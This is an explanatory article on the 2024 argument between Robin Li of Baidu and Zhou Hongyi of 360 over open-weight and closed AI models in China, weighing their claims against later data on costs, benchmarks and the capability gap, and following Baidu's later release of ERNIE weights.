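# Robin Li and Zhou Hongyi on open-source and closed AI models in China: the 2024 dispute and its outcome

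## What did Robin Li and Zhou Hongyi say, and in what order?

In April 2024 two Chinese technology executives disagreed over whether AI companies should publish their models for anyone to download. Robin Li (Li Yanhong) is co-founder and chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine and launched Ernie Bot, an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT, in March 2023. Zhou Hongyi is co-founder and chairman of 360, also known as Qihoo 360, a security company known for its antivirus software. The two firms have competed in web search since 2012. Li argued that publishing models made little sense and that unpublished models would stay ahead. Zhou called claims of that kind nonsense.

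On 13 April, Zhou responded to a speech that Li had given to Baidu's staff and that had reached the press the next day. At Baidu's developer conference on 16 April, Li predicted that open models would fall further and further behind. People often describe Zhou's remarks as a reply to this prediction, but he spoke three days before Li made it.

### Open and closed models

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of a closed model (闭源模型) keeps those numbers on its own machines and sells access through an API, which lets customers send text and receive answers, usually for a fee based on the amount of text processed. The developer of an open-weight model posts the numbers online, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model, and the developer cannot switch off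 those copies. Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) gives the example of Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province who found closed models too expensive and too risky for his work. By the end of 2023, he had built his system on Qwen-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that Alibaba had published.

Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model to produce answers, as opposed to training it. An API customer pays it as part of the fee, while a user like Liu pays for the graphics chips and electricity directly. Much of the dispute is about which option is cheaper.

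Two techniques, fine-tuning and distillation, come up repeatedly. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change or specialise its behaviour. Anyone who has the model's weights can do this without the developer's permission. The developer of a closed model can also sell fine-tuning as a service. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu's AI Tools Turn Everyone Into a Developer*, customers of Baidu's ModelBuilder pick a base model, set the fine-tuning options and deploy the result. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it keeps much of the larger model's ability. Baidu made its lighter models, ERNIE Speed, ERNIE Lite and ERNIE Tiny, by compressing and distilling the full-size model, according to ContentGrip's *Create 2024 a look at Baidu's Ernie models and AI tools*. Li relied on these smaller models in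 his argument, comparing them with open models on price.

Li and Zhou both used "open-source models" (开源模型) to mean open-weight ones. Open-source software comes with its source code, so a programmer can read it, correct it and rebuild the program. Published weights are the product of training, and they usually come without the training data. The licence may also carry conditions. Meta's terms for its Llama 2 model, for example, set a limit for very large companies (Fortune, 2023). Openness in AI "can mean a lot of different things", according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Shanghai Jiao Tong University report, describes serious disagreement over the definition. Li later used this ambiguity in his own argument.

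### The Chinese market in early 2024

Baidu was the large Chinese company most committed to keeping its models closed. It claimed more than 100 million users for Ernie Bot by the end of 2023 (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). By mid-April 2024 it claimed 200 million users, 85,000 business customers and more than 200 million API calls a day. Its flagship model was ERNIE 4.0.

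Alibaba, by contrast, began releasing its Qwen models (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese) as open source in August 2023 and kept adding to them, with language models of several sizes and models for images and code. Caixin also puts the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the start-ups ModelBest and 01.AI on the open side. Meta's Llama was the common foreign reference point for open models. Liu (2024) pointed out in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* that outside developers could build their own applications on Llama, but that this weakened Meta's control over security and revenue. OpenAI's GPT-4, the model that Chinese developers measured themselves against, was closed.

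### From 11 to 16 April

Li gave the internal speech on 11 April, and the financial news service Yicai published Liu's report of it on the 12th. In English, Liu reported Li as saying that the significance of open-source language models is "minimal". TechNode reported him as saying that such models "make little sense", which became the usual wording. TechNode's version is slightly harsher, because something can have little significance and still make sense.

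Li argued that the open models on the market were mostly small and that nobody had tested them at scale. People can read Linux code and see what it does, he said, but they can't tell from a model's published parameters "why the parameters are the way they are". He also said that although outsiders might contribute to Llama, Meta did the main development. In his view, only closed models brought in the money to pay for computing power and talent, and they were cheaper to run and faster to respond than open models of equal ability. He added that the best foundation models in both China and the United States were closed.

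He also explained, for the first time, why Baidu had kept ERNIE closed. Baidu had debated the question intensely when Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan in Chinese) came out in 2023, according to a Kuai Technology news item that a forum user, tidb狂热爱好者, reposted in *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*. The company expected the market to have more than one open model anyway, so adding its own would make little difference. This position is much more modest than the headlines suggested, because it explains one company's decision in one market and would hold even if open models turned out to be very good.

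Li also made a forecast in the speech. Futu, a brokerage that carries financial news, reported him as saying that closed models would continue to lead in ability, and not just for the moment. Zhou could have been replying to that forecast.

Zhou spoke at the 27th Harvard College China Forum in Boston. His own company's summary, 360 Tech Engineering's *Key Takeaways from Zhou Hongyi's Speech at the 27th Harvard China Forum*, dates the speech to 13 April, US Eastern time. Caixin reported that he dismissed claims that open models are inferior as "nonsense", and that many people took this as an answer to Li. The company's list of sixteen takeaways omits the remark. Most of the list is a pitch to entrepreneurs. Zhou urged them to start from a pressing business problem and train a specialised model for it, rather than build a general model and then look for a use.

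Zhou also conceded on that list that open-source models were not yet at GPT-4's level. But he said a company could still beat GPT-4 in a single field by taking an open-source model, concentrating on that field and adding its own data, and 360 claimed to have done so in cybersecurity. Zhou said such a model needed tens or hundreds of billions of parameters rather than a trillion. It would run on consumer-grade graphics chips, he said, and the cost would drop from hundreds of millions of yuan to between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand.

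Li and Zhou disagreed less in their speeches than the word "nonsense" suggests. Both thought that the strongest general model of the day was closed, but they differed on whether that should matter to a business. Li judged an open model by what it could do as released and what it cost to serve, while Zhou judged it by what a company could turn it into.

Li then gave his keynote at Create 2024, Baidu's developer conference in Shenzhen, on 16 April to an audience of more than 5,000. People usually attribute to this speech the line that open-source models will fall further and further behind, but contemporary summaries focus on other points. Baidu Tech Salon's summary covers the ERNIE family, three toolkits for building applications and a method of sending easy requests to small models and hard ones to ERNIE 4.0. It does not mention open models. TMTPost's *Gap Between AI Development in China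 and that in the U.S*, published that September, recalls Li saying that open models might be cheaper at first but often lacked the efficiency and effectiveness of commercial ones. The closest match to the famous line is in Caixin's June article, where Li expects closed models to gain "an expanding edge" as the technology advances.

Caixin says that Li had made this forecast before Zhou spoke, which would place it in the internal speech. The Futu report partly supports this, but it has Li predicting a lasting lead, which is a weaker claim than a growing one. The popular version is therefore partly right in substance but wrong about the order of events, since Zhou cannot have been answering the keynote, though he had probably already heard a milder form of its best-known prediction.

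### July: the argument at the World AI Conference

The dispute resumed in the first week of July, when several of the people involved spoke within three days at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

On 4 July, Li narrowed the claim, saying that closed models were stronger than open ones of the same size. An open model could catch up only by using more parameters, he said, which made it slower and more expensive to run. Liu's *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (2024) and Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024) both report this version. It is easier to test than the April claim, and it allows that a large open model could match a closed one.

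Li also said that many people confused open models with open-source code. A company that downloads a model, he argued, gets only a set of parameters and still has to do its own fine-tuning and safety training. Even with the source code, it would not know what data had shaped those parameters, or in what proportions, so it could not build on the work as a Linux programmer can. He accepted that open models had a place in research and teaching, but said that any foundation model, open or closed, was worthless without applications.

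In a sharper insult that people remember from that month, Li called open-source models an "intelligence tax" (智商税), Chinese slang for money that people lose because they don't know better. TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*, written the following April, translates the term as "intellectual tax" and reports Li's reasoning that closed models such as Ernie Bot and ChatGPT were both more powerful and cheaper.

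Alibaba answered at the same conference on 5 July, when Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, repeated that his company would stay with open source, as Longport's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024) reported. He said most developers and smaller companies could not afford to train a large model themselves. He claimed that Alibaba's published models had reached GPT-4's level, had overtaken many closed ones and were "truly narrowing the gap". Alibaba cited the OpenCompass evaluation, which placed its open Qwen2-72B just below GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Downloads of the open Qwen models had doubled in two months to more than 20 million. Of all the replies to Li that year, this one most directly contradicted his forecast that the gap would widen.

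Fu Sheng, chairman and chief executive of the software company Cheetah Mobile, applied the same insult to paid closed models, calling them the "stupid tax" in remarks that TMTPost reported from the conference. He said companies were spending millions a year on licences and API fees for a showpiece that their employees could not use, while open models already did the job without licence fees. Fu was building custom AI applications for businesses, so cheap models suited him. But he also said that he did not belong entirely to the open-source camp, that closed models "might be slightly better" because of the money and people behind them, and that no open model had surpassed GPT-4 in overall capability, though an open model was good enough for many of his clients' uses.

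### August and September

Zhou Hongyi returned to the subject at 360's security conference, where product announcements began on 31 July. "360 strongly supports open source," he said, according to Sun (2024), in *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models*. He did not want large models to become exclusive tools for a few companies to make money. Sun does not report any reply by Zhou to Li's keynote. Zhou's practice was more mixed than this statement suggests. He defended developers who charge by usage, arguing that inference costs them money. The security model that 360 announced as free was free to customers who bought its standard products. The AI Assistant launched at the event used models from 15 providers, including Baidu.

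Li last restated his 2024 argument in another internal talk, which Sina Technology obtained and published on 11 September. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) gives the questions and answers at length. An employee asked whether the barriers between large models had disappeared. Li said no. He said new models matched GPT-4o on test sets because their makers trained for the tests, but the gap in real use was still large. He thought it would grow in favour of whoever could keep investing for years. TMTPost presented this as a prediction that China would fall further behind OpenAI, but in the transcript Li is talking about models in general.

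Li was next asked whether open models were closing the gap, and whether that would ruin the companies selling closed ones. He referred to his previous answer, then turned to cost. He said closed models should be called "commercial models" because many customers share the cost of machines and research, whereas a company that installs an open model has to keep its own chips busy. Baidu's chips, he said, ran at over 90 percent utilisation. He said open models had value in education and research but "no advantage" in business, where efficiency and the lowest cost decide.

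## Were the arguments sound, and did open models fall behind?

Li made four arguments against open models in 2024, and some have held up better than others. His argument about cost was flawed from the start, but the one about money still explains a good part of the lead that closed models hold in late 2026. That lead is smaller than his forecast implied.

### Can outsiders improve a model?

In the September 2024 talk that Wallstreetcn published, Li again contrasted open models with Linux, where each programmer builds on the previous one's fixes. He argued that an open model gains little from its community.

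Li was right about the mechanics. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and none of them corresponds to a line of code that a reader could find and correct. When two groups fine-tune the same model, nobody has a dependable way to combine their versions as programmers combine two patches. The original developer also still does most of the work, as he said of Meta and Llama. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in late 2026, came from a single Beijing start-up, Moonshot AI. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the last stage of training.

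But outsiders can build on a model without sending anything back. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged that it based one of its top products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*). Rival laboratories also build on each other's models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it added six smaller models, which it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs. Alibaba and Meta could then build on DeepSeek's models in turn.

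The community around open models is therefore mostly a few dozen companies that read each other's papers and reuse each other's weights, quite unlike the volunteers who maintain Linux. It is hard to say how much this speeds up anyone's progress. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) argues that Chinese firms published their weights partly to draw on researchers worldwide and improve faster, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the effect.

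### Does closed-model revenue buy a lead?

Li also argued that only closed models could earn enough to secure computing power and talent. The first part of this argument, that money brings computing power, holds up well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, roughly eleven times the approximately 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

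The second half of the argument, that more computing power leads to a lasting lead, is weaker. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, against 150 for GPT-5. By these figures, OpenAI's much larger spending gave it a lead of about half a year. A follower can spend less because the leader has already shown which approaches work.

Li also assumed that a developer who publishes a model gives up the income from it. But Moonshot sells access to its models through an API, as closed developers do, and it opens the paid service before releasing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November. After that date any cloud company could sell the same model, so Moonshot had less than two weeks as the only seller. Overseas cloud companies collect the fees when they run Chinese open models, but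 Shao and Graylin point out that these companies also carry much of the cost, so the developers need fewer chips of their own.

Closed developers have earned far more than open ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and in late October Anthropic and OpenAI had the five highest-scoring models on a leading index. This was probably Li's best argument. It is a reason to expect closed models to stay ahead, but not to expect their lead to grow.

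### Are closed models cheaper to run?

The arithmetic behind Li's argument about shared hardware is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens an hour (a token is a word or a piece of one). The cost of a million tokens is then $2 divided by the share of the server's capacity in use:

| Load | Tokens produced per hour | Cost per million tokens |
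|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 million | $2.00 |
| 60% | 6 million | $3.33 |
| 10% | 1 million | $20.00 |

At the 90 percent load that Li claimed for Baidu's chips, the cost would be about $2.22. A company that runs a private copy at 10 percent load pays nine times as much for the same text.

The cost difference in this comparison comes from how busy the servers are, not from whether the model is open or closed. A cloud company can download an open model, run it on the same $20 server and sell access to thousands of customers. If they fill 90 percent of the server's capacity, the company's cost is also $2.22. The company has no training costs to recover, because the developer paid them, and it has to compete on price with every other company offering the same model.

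Many companies now do this. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 19 companies serving Kimi K3.1 Pro and 27 serving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In his September talk, Li said Ernie produced more than a trillion tokens a day and asked how many any single open model produced. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. AI use grew everywhere in those two years, so the comparison favors Fireworks, but open models clearly found enough customers to keep shared machines busy.

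Li's point still holds for a company that runs its own copy of a model but uses it lightly. Such a company may accept the extra cost for other reasons, such as keeping its data in-house.

The price evidence is mixed on whether closed models cost less than open ones at equal ability. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per test task, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and about half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.80. Open models had a clearer advantage among cheaper models. Shao and Graylin cite figures showing that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and cost 60 percent less per task, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent.

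By October, though, a closed model was the better buy near the top of the market. Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed GPT-6.1 Sol had the same list price, $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That month Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Sol at 55 and the Kimi model at 46 on a revised index. None of this shows what the models cost to run, because prices include profit margins and closed developers don't publish their costs.

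The same secrecy prevents anyone from testing Li's narrower claim, made in July 2024, that an open model needs more parameters to match a closed one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can say how large its rivals are. Total size has also become a poor guide to running cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has the same total but uses only 104 billion parameters for any given token.

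### Who has the best teacher?

Li's remaining argument was that a small model distilled from a large closed flagship would beat an open model of the same size. To distil a model, the developer runs the large model, called the teacher, on many prompts, records its answers and trains the small model to reproduce them. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can also record the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the finished text because they include likely tokens that the teacher did not choose. The small model learns from clean, worked answers and usually performs better than it would if trained on raw text alone.

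Having a large flagship model to distil from was a real advantage for Baidu in April 2024, when open developers had weaker ones. But that advantage shrinks once somebody publishes a strong model that others can distil from. DeepSeek distilled its six small models of January 2025 from R1, which is open. Anyone with the hardware can now distil from Kimi K3.1 Pro, with access to its output probabilities.

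Closed developers still have the best models to use as teachers when training smaller ones, and their small models may be better as a result. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's revised index. No model with public weights at the time scored above 32. One of the models that scored 32, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters. This is consistent with Li's argument but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's size or say exactly how it trained the model.

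Keeping a flagship closed may also fail to stop competitors from learning from it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training their models on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities. O'Brien reports that Beijing calls such accusations groundless. If Anthropic is right, some of closed developers' research spending ends up improving open models, and Li's arguments about revenue and distillation begin to conflict.

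### How well did Zhou's case hold up?

Zhou cited the record of open-source software, the number of people who can contribute to an open project, and the specialised models that companies could build and run themselves.

The software record is less one-sided than he suggested. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, divides it into two groups. Open projects led in web servers, programming languages, containers and big data, and closed products had to keep up. Closed products came first in operating systems, virtualisation and mobile software, and open ones tried to catch up. RedMonk places AI models firmly in the second group. This weakens any claim that openness leads to the best product, but it hardly supports Li, because Linux also started behind closed products and still became the standard operating system for servers.

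Zhou was right that having many contributors would help open models, although the contributors turned out to be companies. Artificial Analysis's comparison of leading open-weight models includes work from Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Nvidia and Thinking Machines in the United States. Li's prediction required all of them to fall behind, so Zhou would be right if only one or two kept up at any given time.

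His argument for specialised models has the most practical support. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 for a coding product is close to what he described in Boston. His claim that such models would run on consumer-grade chips holds only for the smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips trail the best models by a year or less. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too big for those chips. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, and a consumer graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B would fit, but it scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

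Open models still trail closed ones in cybersecurity, the field in which 360 claimed to have beaten GPT-4. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is a general model, so this doesn't refute Zhou's claim about specialised ones, but the only evidence for 360's result is the company's own claim.

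### How far behind are open models?

Two common measures of the capability gap are the difference in test scores on a given day and the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. They can make the gap look very different. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that in June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier but trailed the best closed model of the day, Claude Fable 5, by nine points.

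Open models were well behind closed ones when Li made his forecast. Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger open models of that spring, on 17 April 2024, the day after his keynote. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), it scores 121. The original GPT-4, then thirteen months old, scores 126. The margins of error overlap, but an open model at that level had not overtaken GPT-4.

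The gap then closed quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the date each major open model's weights became public with the release date of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from a version of Artificial Analysis's index that puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
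|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Li's prediction ran into trouble about three months after his keynote, when Meta released Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's releases did more to change opinion. DeepSeek-V3, published at the end of December 2024, scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of the November version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 129. In January DeepSeek followed it with R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, only the previous autumn. According to an Epoch AI newsletter, R1 rivalled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Cloutier and colleagues are less impressed, saying that nobody used R1 for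 economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but a model can score well on tests without being a useful product.

Kimi K3 came closer on both counts. When Moonshot launched it in July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world with a score of 57, three points behind Claude Fable 5. It came second on a private test of long office tasks. On a test of factual knowledge, however, its hallucination rate was 51 percent, up from 39 percent for the previous Kimi model. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026).

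The latest figures are Raschka's for 3 December 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the lag grew by a day each day because Moonshot released nothing better. Measuring only on release days therefore makes the lag look shorter than it is for most of the year.

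Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day in a period. For each day, it finds the best open model, then the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. By this method, the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The method favors open models because it counts them as level whenever statistical noise could plausibly explain the difference. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag becomes six months.

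Public tests probably also overstate how good open models are. Li complained in 2024 that developers trained for the tests, and later evidence supports him. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60 percent of it rested on private questions or withheld answers, and the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading closed model grew from 3 points to 12. The revision also added harder science tasks, on which open models did badly, so withholding questions and answers can't explain the whole increase.

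### Three readings of Li's forecast

If Li meant that the gap would keep widening, he was wrong about the next two years, at least when the gap is measured in time. Open models went from more than a year behind GPT-4 to a few months behind its successors. The case for some widening since early 2025 is stronger. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1, and Epoch AI's average gap has grown by a month.

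Cloutier and colleagues attribute this back-and-forth to a cycle in which a closed laboratory finds a new way to make models more capable and jumps ahead, and others then work out how it was done and catch up. They count three such rounds, and say that open models took half as long to catch up in each round as in the one before. Li's prediction therefore looks correct just after a jump but wrong a year later.

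Li was right if he meant only that closed models would stay ahead, the milder version of his claim in his internal speech. Open models have led on single tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October 2026, but no open model has ranked first on any of the broad indexes. Even if open models stay the same number of months behind, the difference in ability can grow if the leading models are improving faster than before. Li told his staff in September 2024 that a constant lead of even six months would be enough to win and might bring 70 percent of the market, but by Raschka's count closed developers have a lead of about half that length.

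The commercial reading, that businesses would see no reason to use open models, has proved the least accurate. O'Brien reports that software developers around the world use GLM-5.2 because it does nearly the same work as the top American models for less money. Price matters much more than a three-month lead to a company whose work the best model from a few months ago could already do, though the lead matters a great deal to companies that need the best model available.

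## What did each company stand to gain, and why did Baidu change course?

In 2024, Baidu, Alibaba and 360 each took the side that suited how it made money. Baidu sold access to a closed model, Alibaba rented out the computers that open models run on, and 360 sold security products that could use anybody's model. Ten months after Li said open models made little sense, Baidu announced it would release open models of its own.

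### How each company made money

Baidu had the most to lose from free models. It charged businesses for ERNIE through its cloud platform, Qianfan, and Li himself said that closed models brought in the money to pay for chips and staff. At the April 2024 conference where Li gave his keynote, Baidu launched three toolkits for building on ERNIE: ModelBuilder, the fine-tuning service; AgentBuilder, for people who wanted to assemble an AI assistant without writing code; and AppBuilder, for application developers. A company that built its product with these tools would probably go on paying for ERNIE. Caixin's summary of its June article mentions concerns about this dependence and about who would own the customers' data.

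Alibaba, by contrast, stood to gain from releasing its models openly. A company can download a Qwen model for free, but it still needs servers to run it on, and Alibaba Cloud rents them out. Caixin's summary lists promoting the cloud business among Alibaba's aims. Other cloud companies can run Qwen too, so Alibaba was betting that enough users would choose its own cloud. In October 2026, Yicai reported an estimate by the market research firm IDC that Alibaba Cloud had 46.6 percent of China's market for hosted language models, the largest share. Publishing models evidently didn't stop Alibaba from selling access to them, but the figure doesn't show that openness won those customers, because Alibaba already had a very large cloud business.

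There is less evidence about 360. On 12 April 2024, the day before Zhou's speech in Boston, the company published a base model with 7 billion parameters and three chat versions of it. The 360Zhinao download page lists an average score of 56.2 across eleven tests for the base model, behind two similar Chinese models, InternLM2-7B (58.0) and ChatGLM3-6B (58.7). 360 therefore gave up little by publishing it, since few customers would have paid for it when higher-scoring models were free. The terms were also stricter than Zhou's speeches might suggest, as anyone who wanted to use the models commercially had to apply to 360 by email.

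360 probably gained more from other companies' open models than from its own. It sold specialised models and security software, so better free models would lower its costs. This motive is inferred from its products. Zhou's public reason for supporting open models was that large models shouldn't belong to a few companies.

An interested argument can still be correct. Li's point about the low cost of busy shared servers suited Baidu, and it was also right.

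### Baidu publishes ERNIE

Baidu changed its position soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. In February it announced that it would open-source its upcoming ERNIE 4.5 series from 30 June. That month, Li told investors that open-sourcing the best models helps them spread because people are curious to try them, and he credited DeepSeek with the lesson.

Fortune (2025) called the decision a major strategic shift. Chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot had overtaken Ernie Bot in popularity, and developers around the world paid more attention to Qwen and DeepSeek. Baidu's advertising business was weak, but its cloud revenue had grown by 26 percent. Wider use of ERNIE could bring customers to the cloud business, although this is again an inference.

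In March, Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 and a reasoning model called X1, and made its chatbot free. It also added DeepSeek's R1, an open model, to its search engine, the company's best-known product, although Li had told his staff six months earlier that open models had no advantage in business.

Baidu published the ERNIE 4.5 weights on the promised date (Fan, 2025, *Baidu open-sources Ernie 4.5 multimodal AI model*). The release contained ten models. The smallest had 0.3 billion parameters and the largest had 424 billion, of which it used 47 billion for each token (TechNode, 2025). Baidu chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models with few conditions. These terms were looser than those 360 had set for its own models the year before.

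### What Baidu still keeps closed

Baidu's next flagship model, ERNIE 5.0, announced in November 2025, was closed again. VentureBeat described it as a proprietary model that processes and generates text, images, audio and video. At about the same time, Baidu published a much smaller model for understanding images. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the smaller model as lightweight and open, and ERNIE 5.0 as giant and closed.

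ERNIE 5.1 followed in May 2026. Businesses and developers could use it through Qianfan and Baidu's website, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6%* (2026). The Decoder reported that Baidu had not released the weights for ERNIE 5.0 or 5.1, so outsiders could not verify its efficiency claims.

Baidu went back to publishing a large language model on 5 November 2026, when it released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, according to 第一财经's *百度开源最新基座模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026). A base model has learned to predict text but needs more training to work well as an assistant. Baidu began selling access to a finished version, Flash Preview, on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). It published the weights on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context*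 (2026). Baidu was therefore the only seller for 13 days, about as long as Moonshot was with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Release | Model | Total parameters | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 series | 0.3 to 424 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| November 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 VL Thinking | 28 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| November 2025 | ERNIE 5.0 | About 2.4 trillion | No |
| April 2026 | ERNIE-Image | 8 billion | Yes |
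| May 2026 | ERNIE 5.1 | Leaner than ERNIE 5.0 | No |
| November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 280 billion | Yes, separate licence |
| November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 280 billion | Yes, Apache 2.0 |

Baidu had partly moved to open source sixteen months before the latest release, which ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) treated as a decisive change of strategy. It publishes small and medium-sized models but has kept its largest one, ERNIE 5.0, to itself. On its profile on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, Baidu declares that ["true simplicity is rooted in open source"](Baidu), which goes further than its practice.

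In November 2025, Campbell (2026, *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*) asked Li why he thought open source was best. Li answered that publishing a model gets it more attention and makes people more willing to try it, but that he didn't think openness was the key to creating value. He added that such models are really "open weight", repeating his July 2024 point that outsiders never see the training data.

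But his view of business use had changed. Li told Campbell that the best model is the one that suits the application, whether small and open or large and closed, as long as it creates more value than it costs. He also estimated that model developers capture perhaps a tenth as much value as chipmakers. If developers earn so little from models, they give up less by publishing one than Li had argued in 2024.

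He described a similar plan at Baidu's annual conference on 12 November 2026. According to *China Science Daily*, he said Baidu would keep developing more advanced foundation models while also optimising models for particular applications. That day, Baidu launched two application-specific models, one of which it had originally built for its own search engine, and offered both to businesses through an API.

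### Did other companies change too?

Moonshot moved further towards openness than Baidu. In 2024 it ran its Kimi chatbot on closed models. It released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025 and has done the same with its leading models since, including Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

Alibaba publishes many models but seems to keep its largest ones closed. The evidence is indirect and comes from a coding leaderboard. 紫牛新闻's *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026) reports that Baidu's model ranked second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones, behind models including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Kimi was the one open model ranked higher, so Qwen3.8-Max must have been listed as closed. Alibaba did publish the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. It was already selling a closed model, Qwen-Max, in 2024, so this is hardly a reversal. Baidu and Alibaba started on opposite sides of the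 dispute and now have fairly similar policies.

### When does it pay to publish a model?

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) offers an explanation that fits Baidu's timing well. Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, compared the scores of 86 language models on MMLU, a general knowledge test marked out of 100, with the score of the best open model available at the time. He estimated that a model 10 points further ahead was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Companies were less likely to publish their models than non-profit developers, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other companies, all else being equal.

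These are correlations, so Habibi also built a mathematical model of the choice. A company owns a language model and some share of the products that could use it. If it keeps the model closed, it collects fees from outsiders, but only its own work improves the model. If it publishes, it loses the fees and gains from outsiders' work. The model's quality in the next period, q′, is then:

- **Closed:** q′ = q + ψK
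- **Open:** q′ = q + ψK + φL

Here q is the current quality, K is the computing power the company puts in, and L is what everyone else puts in. The numbers ψ and φ measure how efficiently each kind of effort improves the model. A company with a small lead over the best open model can't charge much, so it does better by publishing. Once the lead is large enough, the fees are worth more than the outside help, and the company stays closed.

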